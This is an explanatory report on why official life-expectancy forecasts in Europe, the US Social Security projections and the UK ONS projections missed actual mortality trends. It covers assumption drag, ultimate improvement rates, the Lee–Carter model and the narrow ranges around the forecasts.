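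The forecast has fallen since 2018, but the older ones still look too low. The office's low alternative for men's life expectancy in 2050 is now 83.5 years, above the high target of 83 that it set in 1999. Similarly, in France, the forecasts INSEE made after dropping its ceiling tracked life expectancy well until about 2018, but Pison and Toulemon (2025) report that recent gains have been smaller than in INSEE's baseline scenario.

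### The fall in deaths from heart disease

The offices expected little progress because they had recently seen little, at least for men. Lundström's Swedish figures show how much life expectancy rose from one five-year period to the next:

| Periods compared | Men, gain in years | Women, gain in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 to 1956–60 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1956–60 to 1961–65 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1961–65 to 1966–70 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
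| 1966–70 to 1971–75 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1971–75 to 1976–80 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1976–80 to 1981–85 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1981–85 to 1986–90 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1986–90 to 1991–95 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1991–95 to 1998 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A forecaster in 1975 who extrapolated from the previous 15 or 20 years would have projected a gain in Swedish men's life expectancy of less than a tenth of a year per calendar year. In Norway, men's life expectancy even fell for a time in the 1950s and 1960s.

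The gains from saving infants were also running out. In France, infant deaths per 1,000 births fell from 51 in 1950 to 27 in 1960 and 18 in 1970. Each baby saved gained about 70 years, so the fall in the 1950s added about 1.7 years to life expectancy and the fall in the 1960s about 0.6. After 1970, preventing every remaining infant death would have added only about 1.3 years. Further progress had to come from older people living longer, but in the middle of the century a French man of 60 could expect to live another 13 or 14 years, hardly more than in the nineteenth century.

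Then deaths from heart disease and stroke began to fall across Western Europe, as they did in the United States after 1968. Demographers call this the cardiovascular revolution. Among Swedish men, these deaths kept rising until the late 1970s. Part of the decline came from healthier habits. About half of Norwegian men smoked daily in 1973 and about a third in 2000, and Lundström thinks that less fatty food and more exercise probably helped in Sweden. The rest came from better treatment. Swedish deaths from heart attacks fell much faster than the number of heart attacks, so more patients must have survived.

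Heart disease was the largest cause of death in late middle age and old age, so the fall in deaths from it had a large effect on life expectancy. Among Swedish men, lower mortality after 65 added about 0.1 year to life expectancy in each five-year period up to the late 1970s, and 0.4 or 0.5 years per period after that. French men of 60 could expect to live another 23.2 years in 2014, seven more than in 1964.

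Smoking probably also explains part of the earlier stagnation. Tømmerås and colleagues link the once-wide gap between men's and women's life expectancy, and its later narrowing, to heart disease and smoking. If so, men's life expectancy was flat in the 1950s and 1960s partly because a temporary epidemic offset other progress, and forecasters mistook this for the approach of a limit.

### Assumption drag, and the forecasters' defence

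Ascher's term for what happened next is assumption drag. Keilman applies it to mortality and describes it as relying on recent data at the expense of the long-term trend. That fits the forecasts of the early 1970s, when the offices gave 15 or 20 years of flat mortality more weight than a century or more of decline. By the late 1980s they were making the opposite mistake, still projecting a plateau although recent data showed rapid gains. In both periods they held to a belief they had formed in the 1960s.

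Some forecasters also seem to have regarded constant death rates as the neutral choice. When the actuary Gunnar Modeen made Finland's first official population projection in 1934, he knew mortality had been falling since the late nineteenth century. He could not say how fast it would fall in future, so he assumed it would not fall at all and rejected any other assumption as speculative. But constant death rates were also a forecast, and an unlikely one after decades of decline.

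In the forecasters' defence, a real change of trend is hard to tell from noise at first. Between 1965 and 1998, life expectancy for Norwegian men fell by as much as 0.4 years in a single year and rose by as much as 0.6. When progress among Swedish men sped up around 1980, their yearly gain went from about 0.06 years to about 0.2. After three years, this had added less than half a year beyond the old trend, a difference that one unusual year could have produced. An office that treated every such movement as a new trend would have constantly revised its forecasts, and most of the revisions would have been wrong. Lundström faced the same problem in 2000, when mortality among middle-aged Swedish women had begun to fall more slowly and he could not tell whether this would last.

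This defence works for forecasts made in the 1970s and perhaps the early 1980s, but not for Norway's 1990 forecast or Sweden's 1994 forecast. After ten years the faster trend had added about a year and a half to life expectancy, far more than chance could explain. Women's mortality had provided evidence even earlier. Swedish women's life expectancy rose by about a year in every five-year period while men's did not rise, and between 1966–70 and 1971–75 lower mortality after 65 accounted for 0.7 of the 1.1 years women gained. Forecasters who thought old-age mortality could not fall much further needed to explain why it was already falling among women.

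Forecasters who cannot tell a trend from noise can still estimate how large their errors might be. Alho did this for Finland using past death rates. For every year from 1915, he extended the trend of the previous 15 years as far as 1994 and measured how far the actual death rates departed from it. The typical error grew from about 6% of the death rate one year ahead to about 60% after 50 years. Errors of that size gave an 80% interval of 76.5 to 86.5 years for the official Finnish forecast of male life expectancy in 2050. Norway's low and high targets for the same year were only six years apart.

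## The US Social Security projections

Social Security, the American public pension system, paid benefits to 59 million people in 2014 out of taxes on the earnings of 212 million workers. Retirees draw benefits until they die, so the system costs more if they live longer than expected. Every year its Trustees publish a report that projects its finances 75 years ahead, using forecasts of death rates prepared by actuaries at the Social Security Administration. The European offices had held death rates constant or aimed at a chosen life expectancy, whereas the American actuaries choose how fast death rates will fall in the long run.

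### The ultimate rate

Kashin, King and Soneji, in *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), describe the calculation. The actuaries divide deaths by age group, sex and cause. For each combination they measure how fast the death rate has fallen over the past 20 years, by fitting a straight line to its logarithm, and then project it in three stages:

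- In the first two years the death rate keeps falling at its recent pace.
- From the third year the pace changes in equal steps until it reaches a chosen "ultimate rate" in year 25.
- From year 25 to year 75 the death rate falls at the ultimate rate.

If the recent pace is g₀ and the ultimate rate is g*, the pace in year i of the middle stage is

g(i) = g₀ + (g* − g₀) × (i − 2)/23

If a death rate has been rising, the actuaries use three-quarters of the recent rise for the first two years. They then add up the death rates from each cause. If the totals look implausible across ages, they adjust some of the ultimate rates and recalculate.

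Suppose death rates at every age have been falling by 2% a year and the ultimate rate is 0.7%. The yearly falls add up to about 4 percentage points in the first two years, 30 in the middle stage and 36 from year 25 onwards, or about 70 in all. Compounded, they cut death rates roughly in half. By the Gompertz rule, each 1% fall in death rates adds about a tenth of a year to life expectancy, so the 70 points add about 7 years by the end of the 75-year period. If the 2% pace continued, the gain would be about 15 years.

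The projected long-run gain in life expectancy depends mostly on the ultimate rate. If death rates had initially been falling by only 0.7% a year, life expectancy would still have risen by about 5.3 years, so a recent trend nearly three times as fast adds less than two years over the whole period. Forecasts for the next few years instead depend mainly on the recent trend, so near and distant forecasts can be wrong for different reasons.

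Until 2011 the actuaries chose 210 ultimate rates by judgement, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes, seven causes of death and three scenarios. From 2012 they used five causes, which reduced the number to 150. The intermediate scenario is the Trustees' best estimate. Death rates fall more slowly in the low-cost scenario and faster in the high-cost one.

It is hard to keep so many linked choices consistent. Kashin and colleagues obtained the detailed forecasts for 2006 to 2100 and found that they eventually showed men aged 50 to 54 as less likely to die of heart disease than men aged 45 to 49. Death rates from diabetes among old men and from cancer among old women had been rising, but the forecasts showed them falling, without explanation.

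Choosing the rates has since become simpler. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) lists six causes of death and uses the same ultimate rates for men and women. The low-cost rates are a third of the intermediate ones and the high-cost rates are double, which leaves 30 rates to choose.

### Forecasts against outcomes

*Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), a companion paper by the same three researchers, compared the Trustees' forecasts with what happened. Every report from 1982 to 2005 underestimated men's life expectancy in 2005, and every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated it for 2010. In the mid-1980s the forecasts for women were too high, which roughly offset the error for men. From 2000 onwards the forecasts for both sexes were too low.

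Some of these misses were large for such short horizons. The 2005 report forecast that a man of 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years, but the actual figure was 17.9. Kashin and colleagues estimate that this error alone meant about 151,000 more male beneficiaries than expected.

The Trustees' low-cost and high-cost scenarios form a range around their best estimate. Only one of 29 such ranges for men's life expectancy at 65 in 2010 contained the actual value. The Trustees attached no probability to these ranges, but in 2011, 2012 and 2013 they wrote that costs were "unlikely to fall outside" them.

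The agency's current method shows how a range can miss the outcome so often. The actuaries start the low-cost and high-cost scenarios from 50% and 150% of the recent pace of decline in death rates. Among American men aged 85, death rates fell by an average of 0.3% a year between 1991 and 2000, which would give a starting range of 0.15% to 0.45% a year. Over the next decade they fell by 2.6% a year. Because the range is proportional to recent progress, it is narrowest when progress has been slow, which is when an acceleration would cause the largest error.

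Kashin and colleagues checked whether the 2007–2009 recession could explain the errors, since death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. Unemployment rose by 4.6 percentage points, and earlier studies suggested this would cut death rates by about 2.3%. The forecast errors for 2010 corresponded to cuts of 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women. The errors had also begun several years before the recession.

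Earlier Trustees' reports had missed in both directions. Waldron (2005), in *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections*, summarizes a 1988 study by Olshansky, who found that the forecasts of the 1970s were too low because they extended the slow progress of the 1950s and 1960s. Those of the early 1980s were too high, especially for women, because they extended the fast progress of the 1970s. The agency's own division of the record into periods makes the pattern easy to see:

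| Period | Men, yearly fall in death rates | Women, yearly fall in death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–1954 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 1954–1968 | −0.5% (a rise) | 0.5% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1999–2009 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 2009–2024 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each period lasted 10 to 18 years, so a forecaster who measures the trend over the past 20 years will often be describing a period that has just ended.

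### The Lee–Carter model

Demographers have proposed replacing most of this judgement with a statistical model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. It describes the death rate m at age x in year t as

ln m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + error

Here a(x) is the average logarithm of the death rate at age x over the base period. The index k(t) represents the general level of mortality in year t, and b(x) is how strongly the death rate at age x responds to changes in k. If k falls by 1 each year and b is 0.01 at age 70, the death rate at 70 falls by about 1% a year. At an age where b is 0.03, the rate falls by about 3% a year.

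Once the model has been fitted, only k needs forecasting. Lee and Carter found that it had fallen in a nearly straight line, so they let it keep falling by its average yearly change, d, with a random shock added each year. The central forecast for h years after the last year of data, T, is

k(T + h) = k(T) + h × d

The random shocks accumulate, so the range around the forecast widens with time and has a stated probability. Death rates at each age keep falling at their average pace in the base period, with no ultimate rate.

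Meseguer (2008) explains in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* that the model's simplicity has a drawback. Because b(x) never changes, the model assumes that if infant mortality fell three times as fast as mortality at 80 during the base period, it always will. But in many rich countries, mortality fell fastest among infants in the first half of the twentieth century, and older people made more progress later. The range also reflects only the uncertainty in k, not any error in b.

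The forecaster still has to choose the base period. The agency notes that Lee and Carter long recommended starting in 1900 but in 2015 suggested 1950, which gives faster projected declines in death rates after age 65. In 2016 Lee projected death rates from data for 1950 to 2011, and the result for Social Security's finances over 75 years was about the same as with the Trustees' own rates. So the choice of model matters less than one would expect from the dispute about it.

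In 2001 Lee and Timothy Miller tested the model on past American data. They used it to forecast life expectancy in 1998 from 1945 and from later years, using only the data up to each date. According to Waldron, the model's forecasts tended to be too low but were always within two years of the actual figure, even from 1945. The Trustees' forecasts were also too low and missed by more.

Waldron adds some qualifications. Most of the Trustees' large errors came from reports before 1980, and their later forecasts for 2000 were much closer and not always low. They forecast life expectancy at 65, which matters most for pensions, more accurately than life expectancy at birth. Forecasters in 1952 could not have used methods invented 40 years later. Lee and Carter designed their model after seeing how steadily American death rates had fallen, so testing it on those same decades overstates its accuracy.

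Meseguer, who worked in the agency's research office, ran a wider test on data from 16 industrialized countries. The test compared Lee–Carter with a model that forecasts the yearly change in death rates separately for each age group. The two models gave similar central forecasts. Both moderately overestimated death rates, most of all among people over 65, so most of their life expectancy forecasts were too low.

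Neither model includes any expert's opinion about future medicine, so excessive caution among experts cannot be the only reason forecasts were low. Old-age mortality fell faster in most rich countries after 1980 than before, and a model that extends the average past rate of decline will miss an acceleration.

The ranges for life expectancy at birth were too wide, since they contained the outcome more often than their stated probability implied. But Lee–Carter's ranges for death rates at the oldest ages, and for the ratio of old people to workers, were much too narrow, and pension planners depend on those figures. In Britain, Waldron reports, the Government Actuary's Department found that its own method, which combined extrapolation with targets, did better than a version of Lee–Carter. The British method could allow for the unusually fast fall in death rates among people born between 1925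 and 1945.

### Why the errors went uncorrected

Kashin and colleagues interviewed people at every level of the forecasting and policy process, on condition of anonymity, to find out why the agency had not corrected its errors.

The actuaries relied on informal judgement, and they could see how each assumption would affect the system's finances as they chose it. Psychologists have found that people in this position can bias their choices without noticing, however hard they try to be fair. The agency had also never published a systematic comparison of its forecasts with outcomes, although its outside advisers had asked in 2007 for regular reports on the accuracy of 10-, 20- and 30-year projections. Because it withheld some of its data and methods, nobody else could reproduce the forecasts and find the mistakes.

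Many interviewees thought the agency valued year-to-year consistency above accuracy. Several said that when advisers pressed hard for a change in one assumption, the chief actuary, Stephen Goss, would sometimes move it part of the way and then offset this by changing an unrelated assumption, so that the forecast of the system's finances hardly changed. Interviewees regularly called him "intellectually biased, but not politically biased".

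Political pressure grew at about the same time as the errors. President George W. Bush campaigned from 2001 for private savings accounts within Social Security, and both parties had reasons to want the forecasts changed. Kashin and colleagues think the actuaries resisted all pressure, as the public would want, and in doing so resisted the evidence that old people were living longer.

This account is plausible for the long-run assumptions, but it explains less of the short-run errors that prompted it, because the ultimate rate barely affects the first decade of a forecast. If the actuaries had raised the rate from 0.7% to 1.0% in the 2005 report, as their advisers wanted, projected death rates in 2010 would have been only about 0.4% lower under the formula above, even counting nine years from the last available data. Projected life expectancy would have been about two weeks higher, while the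 actual error was 1.3 years.

Most of that miss must have come from the starting trend. The data behind the 2005 report ended in about 2001, and progress had been mostly slow for the 20 years before that. A forecaster with no political worries would have made much the same error by following the procedure. The interviews are better evidence about why the agency kept the procedure for so long. But they are anonymous, and the three researchers favour a statistical method of their own, so their account needs some caution.

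### The agency's reply

The Social Security Administration published its answer in May 2015 as Actuarial Note 156, *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports*, by Goss and four colleagues, who agree about the direction of the errors. Mortality over age 65 fell by 1.86% a year from 1968 to 1982, by 0.25% a year from 1982 to 1999 and by 1.62% a year from 1999 to 2010. Forecasts made soon after 1982 therefore overestimated the decline, and those made soon after 1999 underestimated it.

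Like the European offices, the US forecasters can argue that a turning point is hard to recognize at first, and their case is stronger because the US trend changed direction more often. Each report also contains actual death rates only up to about four years before its date. Death rates among women over 65 stopped improving between 1990 and 2002, so the 2007 report projected no gain for them in the years just after 1998. Their death rates then fell sharply from 2004.

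This does not excuse the narrow ranges, though, because forecasters who know that progress speeds up and stalls can at least publish a range wide enough to include the next change in pace.

Goss and colleagues also dispute the data that Kashin and colleagues used, which came from the Human Mortality Database, an international collection that combines death certificates with census estimates. Goss and colleagues calculate mortality after 65 from the records of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, which requires proof of age and counts both deaths and living members. Between 1982 and 2010, life expectancy at 65 rose by about 0.4 year more in the database than in the Medicare records, which could explain up to about a third of the 1.3-year miss for men. Kashin and colleagues say they repeated their analysis with the agency's own figures and found no important differences.

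The note says that another turning point might be near or might already have happened. In its 2026 figures, the agency dates that turning point, the end of the fast period, to 2009. From the 2011 report onwards, the actuaries gave more weight to recent data, so the reports for 2012 to 2014 projected faster gains even though the decline in death rates had already slowed. The 2014 report's forecast was very close for 2011 and 2012, but after 2009 death rates fell at less than a third of their pace in the previous decade, so the gains it projected for later years have probably proved too high.

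Other researchers drew different lessons from the alternating errors. Wilmoth blames forecasters for using too short a base period and reacting to passing fluctuations. Olshansky argues from the same record against extrapolating at all. Waldron notes that most official forecasters in rich countries, like the Trustees, expected progress to slow.

The Trustees' forecasts also had more competition than their critics acknowledged. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending, assumed faster gains in life expectancy than the Trustees did. Kashin and colleagues, by contrast, write that the CBO took its demographic forecasts from the Social Security Administration.

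### The Technical Panels

About every four years the independent Social Security Advisory Board appoints a Technical Panel of outside experts to review the Trustees' assumptions. Lee wrote the mortality recommendations of the 1999 panel, and Wilmoth those of the 2003 panel. Both panels thought that the Trustees expected too little progress, as did their successors in 2007 and 2011. The agency's figures show the ultimate rates for people aged 65 and over that each panel recommended, and the Trustees' rates before and after:

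| Panel | Recommended | Trustees before | Trustees after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.99% | 0.50% (1999 report) | 0.66% (2000 report) |
| 2003 | 0.90% | 0.70% (2002 report) | 0.68% (2004 report) |
| 2007 | 1.00% | 0.68% (2004 report) | 0.65% (2008 report) |
| 2011 | 1.26% | 0.66% (2011 report) | 0.64% (2013 report) |

Kashin and colleagues accuse the Trustees of consistently ignoring the panels. The first row of the table is an exception, because the Trustees moved about a third of the way toward the panel's figure within a year. After that they hardly moved, which fits Ascher's assumption drag.

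The 2003 panel had good reasons to expect faster progress. In Wilmoth's comparison of 15 rich countries, the United States was one of only four where progress after age 65 did not speed up during the 1980s and 1990s. He thought the American slowdown was temporary, partly because many women had taken up smoking decades earlier and were by then dying from it. He advised the Trustees to expect a recovery, which came between 1999 and 2009.

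Between 2009 and 2024, the decline in death rates slowed to 0.5% a year for men and 0.4% for women. The period includes the pandemic, but neither 2009 nor 2024 was among the worst-affected years. By the Gompertz rule, declines at this pace add about 0.7 years to life expectancy over 15 years. The 1999 and 2003 panels had recommended assuming declines of about 0.94% and 0.93% a year for all ages together in the first quarter of the century, which would have added about 1.4 years over the same 15 years. Progress was also slower than the 0.78% a year that the Trustees assumed in 2003.

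The panels' recommendations look more accurate over a longer period. Including the fast decade, death rates fell by about 0.9% a year between 1999 and 2024, close to what both panels recommended and somewhat faster than the Trustees assumed. The comparison is rough because the panels and the agency weighted ages differently, and the result depends on the starting year. The panels' ultimate rates, for the 2020s to the 2070s, have hardly been tested yet.

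The 2011 panel's recommendation has proved the least accurate. It recommended assuming that mortality would fall 1.26% a year at all ages, the highest rate of any panel, just after the fastest decade of improvement since the 1970s had ended. Outside experts were apparently as likely as the actuaries to mistake a decade of fast improvement for a lasting trend. The 2019 panel was more cautious about the near future, recommending an ultimate rate of 1% but little or no improvement over the following few years.

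### The 2026 projections

The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* keeps the previous year's ultimate rates of mortality decline, which apply from 2050. In the intermediate scenario, overall death rates fall by 0.73% a year for men and 0.69% for women between 2050 and 2100. The average annual decline for both sexes over 2025 to 2100 is 0.73% in that scenario, 0.25% in the low-cost scenario and 1.28% in the high-cost one. The actuaries based the starting trend on 2009 to 2019 and 2024, leaving out 2020 to 2023 so that the pandemic would not distort it.

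They defend the intermediate rates by arguing that antibiotics, clean water and wider access to medical care will lower death rates less in future than they did in the past century. They add that health spending, which rose from 5% of national income in 1960 to 18% in 2024, cannot keep growing as fast, and that obesity will do more damage. They also cite a 2016 study in which medical researchers and clinicians at Johns Hopkins University forecast progress by cause of death.

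That study supports the Trustees' rates for some diseases better than for others. For people aged 85 and over, it forecast that death rates from heart disease and stroke would fall by 0.5% a year for women and 0.6% for men between 2009 and 2040. The Trustees assume an ultimate rate of 1.5%. The actuaries note the close agreement on cancer and respiratory disease but do not discuss the gap for heart disease, where the official forecast is, unusually, much more optimistic than the doctors'.

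The Trustees' rates imply a life expectancy of 81.7 years in 2056. The CBO, which extends each age group's average mortality decline between 1950 and 2019, forecasts 82.3, and the Census Bureau's 2023 projections give 83.8. The Trustees' reports of 2000 to 2003 forecast 82.0 for 2060 and 82.8 for 2070, which implies about 81.7 for 2056. Calculated the same way, the 2003 panel's forecast was about 83 years and the 1999 panel's about 84. The official forecast for the 2050s is almost the same as it was more than two decades ago, despite swings in the data since.

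## The UK projections: too low until about 2010, too high afterwards

British official forecasters, like the American ones, assume that the pace of decline in death rates will move from its current level towards a chosen long-term rate over 25 years. According to Gallop (2008), in *Mortality Projections in the United Kingdom*, the Government Actuary's Department made the projections from 1954 until January 2006, when the ONS took over. A new set normally appears every two years and is named after its starting year, so the 2012-based projections start from the 2012 population.

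In year t of a projection, the improvement rate at a given age is a weighted average of a starting rate s and the long-term rate L:

i(t) = [1 − w(t)] × s + w(t) × L

In the current version, the weight w rises from 0 to 0.5 by the ninth year and to 1 by the 25th. The ONS takes s from a model of death rates over the past 50 years, which splits improvement into effects of age, calendar year and generation. The ONS sets the calendar-year effect to zero for future years, so s reflects the typical pace of the past half-century more than that of the last few years. Before the 2022-based projections, the forecasters took s from the most recent reliable data.

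### Projections of life expectancy in 2001

In the BBC column *Different ways of seeing stats*, Blastland (2009) listed official projections of life expectancy for 2001. The actual figures were 75.8 years for men and 80.5 for women.

| Base year | Men | Error | Women | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 71.9 | −3.9 | 78.6 | −1.9 |
| 1975 | 70.4 | −5.4 | 76.7 | −3.8 |
| 1979 | 70.6 | −5.2 | 76.9 | −3.6 |
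| 1983 | 72.3 | −3.5 | 79.3 | −1.2 |
| 1987 | 73.8 | −2.0 | 79.9 | −0.6 |
| 1992 | 75.4 | −0.4 | 80.6 | +0.1 |

Male life expectancy passed the 1979-based projection for 2001 almost immediately. It was 70.7 years in 1980–81, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. By 1990–91 it was 73.0, which was also above the 1983-based figure.

The 1971-based projection was more accurate than the next two, although it covered a longer period. Between 1971 and 1975 the forecasters cut their figure for 2001 by 1.5 years for men and 1.9 for women, just as men's death rates began to fall faster. Gallop reports that men's mortality in England and Wales fell by 0.5% a year from 1961 to 1971, 1.2% from 1971 to 1981, 1.8% from 1981 to 1991 and 2.3% from 1991 to 2004. Women's mortality fell at a steadier 1.1% to 1.6% a year, which helps explain why the errors for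 women were smaller. The acceleration came largely from the fall in heart disease and stroke that also surprised forecasters at the other European offices.

ONS (2025, corrected March 2026) reviewed the accuracy of all ONS projections since 1971 and found that projections of life expectancy 20 years ahead were too low by an average of 2.5 years for men and 1.5 for women. Since the comparison ends in 2022, these averages cover only projections made up to about 2002 and include none of the later ones that were too high. As elsewhere, the errors were easy to miss in the population totals. By 2013, the 1975-based projections had overestimated births by 3 million and deaths by almost 3 million, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

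### More optimistic projections, 2004 to 2010

In December 2002 the government appointed a Pensions Commission to review private pension saving. It concluded that the 2002-based projections assumed too little improvement in mortality, and the forecasters raised their assumptions in the next two rounds.

According to Gallop, an actuary who worked at both the Government Actuary's Department and the ONS, the forecasters started the 2006-based projections from improvement rates of about 3.6% a year for men and 2.3% for women. They assumed these would fall towards 1.0%, the twentieth-century average, by 2031. They made an exception for people born between 1923 and 1940, whose death rates had fallen unusually fast for decades. This advantage faded in the 2004-based projections but lasted in the 2006-based ones, with a long-term rate of up to 2.5% for those born around 1931.

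Although the projected rate of improvement slowed from 3.6% to 1.0%, the high starting rates kept the average high for a long time. In England and Wales, the forecasters expected mortality to fall by 2.2% a year over the next 23 years for both sexes. Over the previous 23 years it had fallen by 2.1% a year for men and only 1.4% for women. The forecast therefore roughly continued the trend for men but assumed a large acceleration for women.

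Starting with the 2010-based projections, the ONS raised its long-term rate of mortality improvement to 1.2%. It later justified this figure as the average for the hundred years to 2013. Fast improvement after 2000 had probably helped lift that average above the twentieth-century one. Outside critics also wanted more optimistic projections. Mayhew and Smith (2012), in *A new method of projecting populations*, still described systematic underestimation of mortality improvements as a common problem in national projections.

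### The slowdown after 2011

By then gains had already slowed. Men's life expectancy rose from 77.2 in 2006 to 79.3 in 2014, but was only 79.4 in 2024. Women's rose from 83.0 to 83.3 between 2014 and 2024. The pandemic does not explain the 2024 figures, because actuaries found that the death rate that year was slightly below the previous record low, set in 2019 (BBC News, *UK death rate 'reaches record low'*, 2025). In *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), the Government Actuary's Department attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of the rapid decline in deaths from heart disease and stroke. It also mentions dementia and pressure on health and social care after the financial crisis.

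The 2012-based projections missed the slowdown almost completely. The ONS projected that life expectancy in 2025 would be 82.2 for men and 85.6 for women. A straight line between its figures for 2015 and 2025 gives about 82.0 for men in 2024, which was 2.6 years too high. The earlier projections had taken 20 years to become too low by that much. For women the error was about 2.1 years. Even the 2006-based projections were too high for women. They put life expectancy at 83.9 in 2017, a level women had still not reached in 2024.

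In the next round, the method delayed the forecasters' response to the slowdown. For the 2014-based projections, they had data on deaths up to 2013. They smoothed the death rates to remove random variation, but found that estimates for the last two years of a smoothed series changed a good deal whenever they added another year of data. So they assumed that the 2011 improvement rates had also applied in 2012, 2013 and 2014. This precaution is reasonable when the trend is steady, but here it carried the pace of the fast period into the years after it had ended. They projected that mortality among men aged 72 in most of the UK would fall by 2.85% from 2014 to 2015, whereas improvement at ages 20 to 79 averaged only about 0.8% a year in the 2010s.

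The panel of demographers that advises the ONS did not correct this. Most of its members were optimistic about future mortality, and most wanted a long-term rate of 1.2% or higher. Most also expected obesity to increase over the next 25 years, but thought it would have relatively little effect on life expectancy.

Later rounds brought the figures down. The table gives the projected gain in men's life expectancy over 25 years:

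| Projections | Start | 25 years later | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006-based | 77.2 (2006) | 82.7 (2031) | 0.22 |
| 2012-based | 79.6 (2014) | 84.3 (2039) | 0.19 |
| 2014-based | 79.3 (2014) | 84.1 (2039) | 0.19 |
| 2022-based | 79.0 (2022) | 82.1 (2047) | 0.12 |
| 2024-based | 79.4 (2024) | 82.4 (2049) | 0.12 |

The ONS kept cutting its life expectancy projections between the last two rounds in the 2010s shown here and the 2022-based round. Its October 2017 projections put male life expectancy in 2041 at 83.4 years, almost a year less than it had projected two years earlier, as Dorling and Gietel-Basten pointed out. The cuts stopped with the 2024-based projections, published in April 2026, which raised the 2049 figure for men by 0.12 years. Even so, the ONS now projects a lower male life expectancy for 2049 than it did for 2031 in its 2006-based projections.

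Some critics used the projections as a benchmark for the nation's health. *Why were there 231 707 more deaths than expected in England* compares deaths between 2010 and 2018 with the 2010-based projections, after adjusting for errors in the projected population. The count is a good measure of how far the forecast missed, but weaker evidence that something had gone wrong with the country's health, because the "expected" deaths come from the ONS's most optimistic projections.

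A forecaster who makes full use of new data should revise upwards about as often as downwards. British forecasters have instead revised in the same direction for long periods. In 1988 a Treasury minister said that the Government Actuary had projected life expectancy about 25 times since 1958, and that the figures had risen almost every time (Hansard, 1988). They rose partly because actual life expectancy was rising. After 2012, forecasters lowered the figures for men in successive projections.

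The forecasters of 2010 were optimistic for good reasons. Decades of evidence showed that their projections had been too cautious, and men's mortality had fallen faster in each decade since the 1960s than in the one before. Their higher starting rates and long-term rate corrected a real bias, but came just before progress slowed. Forecasters in the 1970s had made the opposite mistake, cutting their projections just before progress sped up. In both cases, forecasters could not see the change coming from recent data.

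They may be making a milder version of the same mistake now. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, thinks the projected gain of 0.12 years a year is far too high to be credible given recent experience. Men gained only about 0.01 years a year between 2014 and 2024. But a bad decade that includes a pandemic may be as poor a guide as the good decade before it, and the ONS now uses a 50-year record that covers both. The difference should show fairly soon, since men's life expectancy should be about 80.1 years by 2030 if the ONS is right.

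### The long-term rate and the variants

In the 2022-based projections, published in January 2025, the ONS cut the long-term rate from 1.2% to 1.1%. It cited more than ten years of slow improvement, and the panel's suggestions for ages 20 to 89 averaged 1.1%. It kept the 1.1% rate in the 2024-based projections because it found no strong case for a change and wanted successive projections to stay comparable.

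The cut had little effect on projected life expectancy. If w, the weight on the long-term rate, rises linearly from zero to one half and then to 1, its values add up to about 15 over the first 25 years and 40 over the first 50. Cutting the long-term rate by 0.1 percentage points therefore reduces the total fall in death rates by about 1.5 points after 25 years and 4 points after 50. By the Gompertz rule, that lowers life expectancy by about 0.15 years after 25 years and 0.4 years after 50.

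Projected life expectancy for men in 2039 fell by much more, from 84.3 years in the 2012-based projections to about 81.1 in the 2022-based ones (the latter estimated from a straight line). By 2022, men's life expectancy was already about 2.5 years below the 2012-based projection, which accounts for most of the fall. Slower projected improvement after 2022 accounts for most of the rest.

The high and low variants differ from the principal projection only in the long-term rate of improvement. For the 2022-based set, the ONS chose a high rate of 1.5% and a low rate of 0.5%. The high rate was the average improvement at ages 20 to 79 between 1980 and 2019. The panel had suggested a low rate of 0.7% to 0.8% for those ages and zero for people over 90, but the ONS used 0.5%, falling to zero at the oldest ages. The 2018-based variants were further apart, at 1.9% and zero. In the 2024-based set, the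 ONS returned the high rate to 1.9% on the panel's advice, because it thought long-term improvement could be substantially faster than in the principal projection.

The Gompertz rule shows what each rate would add to life expectancy if it applied in full at every age for 50 years:

| Long-term rate | Where the ONS uses it | Years added in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Low variant | 2.5 |
| 1.1% | Principal projection | 5.5 |
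| 1.5% | High variant, 2022-based | 7.5 |
| 1.9% | High variant, 2024-based | 9.5 |

The principal projection in the ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) is close to the rule, with life expectancy rising by 5.6 years for men and 5.0 years for women between 2024 and 2074.

The variants should differ by less than they appear to in the table, because they all start from the same rates and diverge only as w grows. With 40 years' worth of effect instead of 50, the gap between the 1.5% and 0.5% variants is about 4 years instead of 5. The lower improvement rates assumed after age 90 narrow the gap further.

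Gallop's figures for the 2006-based variants show the same thing. The variants had long-term rates of 2.0% and zero for most ages, so by the rule they would differ by 8.8 years after 44 years. The published gap in 2050 was 8.1 years for men and 6.3 for women. The forecasters moved women's rates towards the long-term figure more slowly at first, which probably explains part of the difference between the sexes.

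Cohort life expectancy is more sensitive to the long-term rate, because a child born today will live mostly in years when that rate applies in full. A boy born in 2024 has a life expectancy of 83.5 years in the low variant, 86.9 in the principal projection and 91.2 in the high variant.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The Government Actuary's Department thinks the possible range is much wider than the 2022-based variants, and the recent past supports this. At 0.5% a year, the rule gives a gain of half a year per decade, but men gained only about a tenth of a year between 2014 and 2024.

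### Pensions and the State Pension age

The British government has promised its current and former employees pensions worth about £1.3 trillion in today's money, and their cost depends on how long pensioners live. If a pension lasts 20 years on average, living another ten weeks makes it last about 1% longer. That would add about £13 billion to the total, ignoring the discount on later payments. *Calibrating tomorrow* notes that a change of a few tenths of a percentage point in the long-term improvement rate can alter both these liabilities and employers' contributions.

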